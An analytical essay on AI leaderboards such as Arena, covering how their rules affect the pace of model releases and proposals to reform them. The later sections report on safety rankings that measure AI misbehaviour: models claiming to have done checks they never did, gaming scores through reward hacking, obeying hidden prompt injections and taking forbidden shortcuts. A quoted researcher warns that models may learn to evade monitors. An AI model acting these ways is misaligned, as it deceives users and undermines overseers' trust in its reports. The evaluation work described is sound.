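Until November 2025, Arena gave models the same rank if their confidence intervals overlapped. These ties had become more common after July 2025, when a new way of weighting votes widened the intervals, as Arena expected. On 14 November, Arena moved the ties into a separate "rank spread" and gave every model its own place in the main column, so people who read only that column again saw a single winner. Arena said the new format was easier to interpret and more accurate about uncertainty.

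Shared ranks would weaken the first step in the argument for haste, that a small gap in score becomes a visible difference in rank. Four models would have tied for first at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's best model needed only 4 more points to join them, so first place would have been easier to reach and less valuable.

Laboratories could exploit ties by launching with few votes. A model with about 1,000 votes has a margin of roughly ±21 points. With a score of 1496, its margin would have overlapped with that of the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1527, and the two would have shared first place, although the new model would lose about 54% of head-to-head votes against Carbon. The tie would disappear as votes came in, but only after the launch-day headline was out. An operator could prevent this by letting models share a rank only if their margins are below some limit, such as ±5 points.

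### Limits on private variants

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit the number of variants a laboratory can test privately and to stop laboratories from withdrawing scores. But Arena's October 2026 policy sets no fixed limit on variants and lets companies test several "subject to our system's constraints".

Arena also still lets companies withdraw unreleased models, and the results stay private. In its answers to users' questions, Arena defends this by saying that companies privately try many variations anyway, and that on Arena the public can influence which one goes forward.

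In September 2025, Arena adopted a "preliminary" warning label for every model it tested anonymously before release. The label covers more models than the one Arena had promised in its reply to the critics, but Arena removes it after "enough" fresh votes instead of the promised 2,000.

A cap would reduce what a laboratory gains by choosing its best variant. If variants differ as much as Singh and colleagues assumed in one of their examples, the best of 27 is about 41 points above the average, and the best of three about 17. A cap would also shorten testing. If one laboratory's variants take part in 40% of battles, as assumed earlier, testing 27 takes four weeks and testing three takes three days. A cap could make rankings fairer and let models come out sooner.

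Large companies could get around a cap on private Arena testing. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and can compare variants that way. A small laboratory has no such audience, so the cap might hurt it most. Companies could also release each variant as a public preview, which would mean more releases.

Publishing every private score would discourage casual testing, since a poor result would be embarrassing. It would also show rivals that a strong model was coming, and they might hurry to release their own first. You-Rank-We-Rank, the method of Hays and colleagues, avoids this problem by removing the benefit of extra entries without publishing anything new.

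### Sealed tests on fixed dates

Cruz and Aji propose an event modelled on school Olympiads, in which contestants know the rules in advance but not the problems. It would run as follows:

1. Organisers publish the rules, including limits on time and length and how they will score the answers.
2. Anyone can propose difficult tasks. In the simplest version, people who propose tasks may not enter models in the same round.
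3. A committee chooses the tasks, locks them away and publishes a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that outsiders can later check that nobody changed it.
4. Laboratories commit to one version of a model before anyone outside the committee sees a task.
5. The organisers run every entry on the same software, with separate tracks for models alone and for models with tools.
6. After the results, they publish the tasks and the scoring code.

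Even the types of task are secret, so a laboratory can't train for a known format. Each laboratory commits to a single entry, so it can't try 27 versions and report only the best.

Cruz and Aji designed the event to make scores trustworthy and do not discuss release dates. They call it an occasional exam but do not say how often it should take place. Fixed dates would change when laboratories benefit from rushing. If the exam took place every 13 weeks, a laboratory that finished a model three weeks beforehand could spend all three on safety tests without losing its chance of first place. On Arena, a rival could take the lead in that time.

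If a leaderboard tested models only once a quarter, a laboratory that expected to finish just after a test would have a strong reason to rush, because otherwise it would wait a whole quarter for the next one. If laboratories finish models at random times and each is willing to cut at most two weeks of work, about 15% of models (2 weeks in 13) would face this pressure, fewer than now. The pressure on those models would be stronger, because the winner would keep first place for 13 weeks instead of the five to seven that leaders have recently lasted.

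The proposal calls for frozen models, which need not be public. A company with closed models can give the organisers access through its own interface and promise not to change the version. If organisers accepted unreleased models, a laboratory could win first place and then test for another two months before release. The argument that leaderboards create pressure to release quickly assumes that a laboratory must release a model to be first, and that would no longer be true.

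Under the exam proposed by Cruz and Aji, a company could still do what Meta did with Maverick, because the frozen model it entered could differ from the one it later released. Organisers could then withdraw the title, as Arena does on its early-release route, but the company would already have had the publicity. Laboratories could also keep competing on Arena between exam dates, because Cruz and Aji want the exam to complement existing rankings.

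### Secret test questions

Keeping the questions secret is simpler than holding an exam. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis did this for 60% of version 5 of its Intelligence Index. After the change, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth.

One explanation for the fall is that Moonshot's model had learned the public questions, or ones very like them. Cruz and Aji describe a similar case with GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. When other researchers wrote new problems in the same style, the accuracy of some models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped by up to 13%. But the fall alone does not show that Moonshot trained on the test, because a new version of an index can also measure different abilities, and when scores are close, a small drop can move a model down several places.

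If a leaderboard keeps its questions secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and mistakes can hide real differences between models. On the original GSM8k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors, but on a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many. Secret questions also do not stop a company from trying many versions of a model and reporting the best result. And to test a closed model, the operator has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could in principle find them.

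Secret questions would make scores harder to inflate by tuning, but they could also lead companies to release models sooner. In the earlier example, two companies each spent a month training for a benchmark, and their ranking did not change. If secret questions made that training useless, both companies could release their models a month earlier, unless they spent the time on other checks.

### Safety documents before listing

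A leaderboard operator could refuse to list a model until its maker publishes the results of its safety tests. Arena does not require a safety report for listing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came out weeks after Google announced the model's first place. If the leaderboard had required a model card before ranking a model, Google would have had to write the card sooner or give up about three weeks at the top. The argument for haste ends with the claim that a week of safety testing loses a laboratory its place and gains it nothing. Under this rule, a laboratory would have to do at least some of that work to get a rank.

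If a leaderboard required companies to document their testing, a company could submit a short document with little information. To prevent this, the operator would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and a website that counts votes has no special expertise in that. The operator could instead require a report from an outside evaluator, but that evaluator would be under the same time pressure as the company.

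A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce, but it would preserve the advantage of releasing earlier. Suppose an operator lists every model 30 days after its release. If laboratory A releases on 1 June and B on 8 June, A enters the list on 1 July and B on 8 July, so releasing a week earlier still gives A a week's lead. However, the delay would separate the ranking from the launch, when a laboratory gains the most publicity from it. Counting only votes cast after release, which Hays and colleagues suggest, would have a similar effect, because no model could take first place on its launch day.

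### Ranking safety itself

Arena took a different approach on 8 October 2026, when it introduced its Alignment Index. The index compares 27 models on 90,000 real sessions in which a model worked as an agent, for example by writing code or searching the web. Arena looks for failures such as actions the user did not authorise, false attribution and "deceptive completion", in which a model claims to have finished work it did not do.

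According to Arena, models improve with each generation, but even the best still claim to have made checks they never made. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Real sessions have an advantage over designed tests because a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But serious failures are rare in ordinary work, which makes it hard to rank models by them. The index has about 3,300 sessions per model on average. If a model fails in 1% of them, Arena would see about 33 failures, with a margin of about 11 either way, so it could not tell a 1.0% failure rate from a 1.2% rate. Many sessions also give a model little chance to do damage. In one week of agent use, Arena found that only 41% of sessions involved running commands on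 a computer.

Other safety rankings use designed tests and get different results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, that combines 17 benchmarks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety uses to measure how often agents take forbidden short cuts.

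| Ranking | What it measures | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Index | Failures in real agent sessions | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | Not in Arena's summary |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Gaming the score instead of doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
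| CheatBench | Probability of cheating | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Grok 78%, Gemini 75%, DeepSeek 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 does well wherever it appears in the table. Grok 4.7 is near the top of Arena's index but cheated in about half of Gray Swan's cases. These results can both be true because Gray Swan's scenarios tempt a model to cheat and most users' requests do not. But xAI could truthfully advertise only the first result, just as laboratories now choose which ability rankings to advertise.

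Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. This is plausible because a laboratory could improve its safety ranking by spending a week correcting a model's behaviour. However, it may still lose first place on the text list that week. The safety score also tends to come after the launch. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, joined Arena's agent list on 2 October 2026, six days before the index came out. A company that feared a bad result would have to run its own checks before launch.

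Laboratories could also raise the score without improving the model. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A company could add such instructions to the version it submits. He also warned that training may teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. A model trained to score well on an index of visible failures might learn to hide its failures.

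Errors in the scoring rules can do similar damage. From June to September 2026, one of Arena's agent measures recorded how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine scored 90%, while a model that made one and did not fix it scored zero, although the second model was far more reliable. Arena changed the measure on 30 September to count every turn it could judge, and two weeks later it corrected a similar fault in its measure of command-line errors. The corrections shifted many models' results. If laboratories had raced for those scores in the summer, some would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

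### Who pays for the ranking

Arena would have to adopt most of these rules itself, and its customers include the companies it ranks. It has sold evaluations to laboratories and other companies since September 2025. Constantin reports that its chief executive acknowledges the income depends on use and is not recurring. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
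|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | None, no paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June) |

One objection to Arena is that the companies it ranks also fund it, as TechCrunch notes in the headline of *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Sacra, a research firm that writes for investors, argues in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that if people suspect money influences the ranking, Arena could lose the public trust its business depends on, even if the suspicion is wrong.

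Arena responds that only anonymous votes count towards its official rankings, as Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains. Voters who don't know which company made an answer cannot favour Arena's customers. Arena has also published its ranking code, some of its votes and the history of its leaderboards. When it raised money in October, it said the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in people's hands, according to Cadena 3.

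None of these sources reports that a customer bought a place on the leaderboard, and anonymous voting is a good defence against biased votes, but it does not ensure that the rules are fair. Arena decides how many variants a company may test, how often each model appears and when to retire an old model, and each of these decisions can help some companies more than others. Outsiders can audit only the part of the votes that Arena releases.

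The effect of Arena's funding on the pace of releases may matter more than favouritism. Sacra notes that Arena's income grows with the number of evaluations its customers run, so it depends on how actively laboratories test and release models. A cap on variants, or a rule that halved the number of releases, would probably reduce that income, though Arena may well support such rules anyway to protect its reputation.

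Arena's data is also valuable to laboratories for training models. In October 2026 Arena published a method for training image models with written criteria and 5 million of its users' votes, and reported that it lifted one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own image list. Unlike the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, this result comes from the live leaderboard, but it concerns image models and a method that also used written criteria. The result makes it more likely that companies with access to many votes can climb faster.

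Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model had the worst result for prompt injection. This is mild evidence that working with an evaluator does not guarantee a company a good score.

### When accuracy makes the race sharper

Declaring ties, limiting variants and keeping questions secret are meant mainly to make a ranking more accurate. Rules that set fixed dates or require safety documents are meant to affect when models are released. Greater accuracy can conflict with reducing the pressure to release quickly, because a more accurate ranking rewards small real improvements more reliably.

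Suppose two models are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of ranking first. One laboratory then improves its model by 5 points. Its new chance of ranking first depends on how many votes each model has:

| Votes per model | Margin of each score | Chance that the better model ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | ±21 | 63% |
| About 4,600 | ±10 | 76% |
| About 18,500 | ±5 | 92% |
| About 116,000 | ±2 | Over 99.9% |

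The improvement raises the laboratory's chance by 26 percentage points with ±10 margins and by almost 50, nearly twice as much, with ±2 margins. Raman and colleagues' example of a contest without a stable outcome depends on the same effect.

Whether a more accurate ranking brings releases forward depends on how a laboratory gets the 5 points. If it needs two more weeks of training, an accurate ranking gives it a reason to wait. If it already has the improvement, an accurate ranking means it can almost certainly take first place by releasing now, before a rival improves too. Accuracy also discourages releases that rely on luck, such as near-identical models entered in the hope of a high score. The ranking doesn't reward an extra week of safety testing in any of these cases, so a laboratory that waits has a reason to spend the time on training.

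A single operator that tried to slow releases would also have to consider its competitors. If Arena listed models only after a safety report or a month's delay, a laboratory could still quote its Artificial Analysis score on launch day, and journalists could still report which model ranked first. Laboratories might then buy fewer of Arena's evaluations. A timing rule would work much better if the main operators adopted it together, but each has a reason to let another go first.
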